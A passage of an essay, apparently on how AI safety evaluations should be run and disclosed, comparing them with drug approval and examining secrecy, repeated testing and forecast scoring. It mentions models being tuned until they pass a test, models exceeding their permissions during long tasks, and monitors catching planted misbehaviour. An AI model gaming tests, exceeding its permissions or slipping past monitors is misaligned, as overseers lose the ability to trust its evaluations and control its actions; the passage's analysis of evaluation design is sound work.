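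The need for secrecy is a stronger argument for testing in private, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But evaluators can read such results in confidence and publish a conclusion, as Anthropic proposes. Keeping a weapon recipe secret protects everyone, while keeping research methods from rival developers mainly protects the company, although it may also slow a race between them. Readers could judge redactions better if the evaluator stated which of these reasons applied to each.

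Developers probably know their models best, but this is partly because they decide who else may study them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says access is not enough without repeatable tests and evaluators with the right expertise.

### Where the comparison with a contest breaks down

A safety test is more like drug approval than a contest for customers, because the product has to pass a threshold. A model that is slightly safer than its rival may still be too dangerous to release. Under Tetenov's rule, the chance that a bad product passes should be no more than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. If a round of safety tests costs $5 million and a release is worth $5 billion, that chance should be at most 0.1%. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that tests for misalignment are far less reliable than that.

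A drug firm has to pay for another trial each time it tries again, whereas an AI developer whose model fails a test can adjust the model and rerun the same test within days. After enough rounds, the model may pass because the adjustments have fitted it to the test. Developers also race to release first, so each has a reason to shorten its tests even if no test compares it with its rivals.

The most important difference is that the marketing company finds out whether it chose well, while an AI developer may not. After a year the company can compare sales with the test result, and it could even pay an evaluator according to how good the prediction was. But if an evaluator puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, a year without one would be almost as likely if the risk were 2%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99% at the lower risk and 82% at the higher one.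 The scoring rules that reward honest forecasters need outcomes, and the outcome that matters most here may happen only once or never.

Evaluators can, however, predict smaller events. Before a model goes into use, they could predict how often it will exceed its permissions in the next 10,000 long tasks, or what share of planted misbehaviour the developer's monitors will catch. A different evaluator could then count what actually happened.
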